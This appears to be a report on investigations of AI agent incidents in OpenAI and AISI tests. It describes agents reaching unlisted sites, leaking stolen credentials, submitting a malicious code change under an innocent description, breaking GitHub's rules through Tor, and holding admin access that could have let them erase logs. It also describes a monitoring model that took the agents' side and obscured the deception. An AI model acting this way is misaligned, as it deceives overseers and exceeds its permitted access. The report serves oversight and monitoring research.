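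METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching for the action that had written each one. It estimated that agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing parts were lost when the agents' environments reset. Without the board as a second record, METR would have had much less basis for either estimate.

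The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

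OpenAI also chose which dates METR could examine, and it could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it, so the account of the earlier alerts remains largely OpenAI's own. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

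### Two criteria and the records that existed

A criterion for OpenAI's test could have prohibited any contact with the internet. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, so a criterion for them would have to allow reading but restrict changes.

| Part | OpenAI's isolated test | AISI's test with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A connection leaves the test environment, directly or through another service | An agent asks an outside service to create or change something, such as an account, a message or a piece of code |
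| Indicator | The destination is on the approved list for that test | The target is on the written list of test targets |
| Limit | No connection to an unlisted destination | No change to an unlisted target without a person's prior approval |
| Confirming feedback | A firewall that the agents can't alter has recorded no data going to unlisted destinations | The outside service has no unapproved account, message or change from the test |

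The records from OpenAI's test were enough to contradict a claim that its agents had met the first criterion. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 on 11 July, so an automatic check on outgoing connections could have raised an alert more than three days earlier. OpenAI doesn't say which record the 8 July time comes from. If it comes from a transcript, the evidence against the agent came from the agent itself. Hugging Face's records are stronger evidence because they included the OpenAI server's name. An employee might also have used that server, but the agents' files contained the same stolen credentials.

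Those records would have been much less useful for showing that an earlier week was free of violations. Agents had administrator control of the package store from 26 June until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, so they could have deleted entries from its log. Even if every remaining entry looked harmless, the store's log alone could not show whether an agent had reached an unlisted site that week.

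In AISI's test, the traffic alert alone wasn't enough to decide the second criterion, because it showed that data had left through Tor but not whether the agent had changed anything at the other end. The proposed code change was public on GitHub, which hosts the project, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Together with the transcript, this was enough to establish a violation.

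The other 112 runs are harder to judge. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in their transcripts, but showing that all 112 met the criterion would also require a complete record of the agents' outgoing requests, kept where the agents couldn't alter it. AISI is now adding finer controls to its simulated networks, and these controls could keep such a record in future tests.
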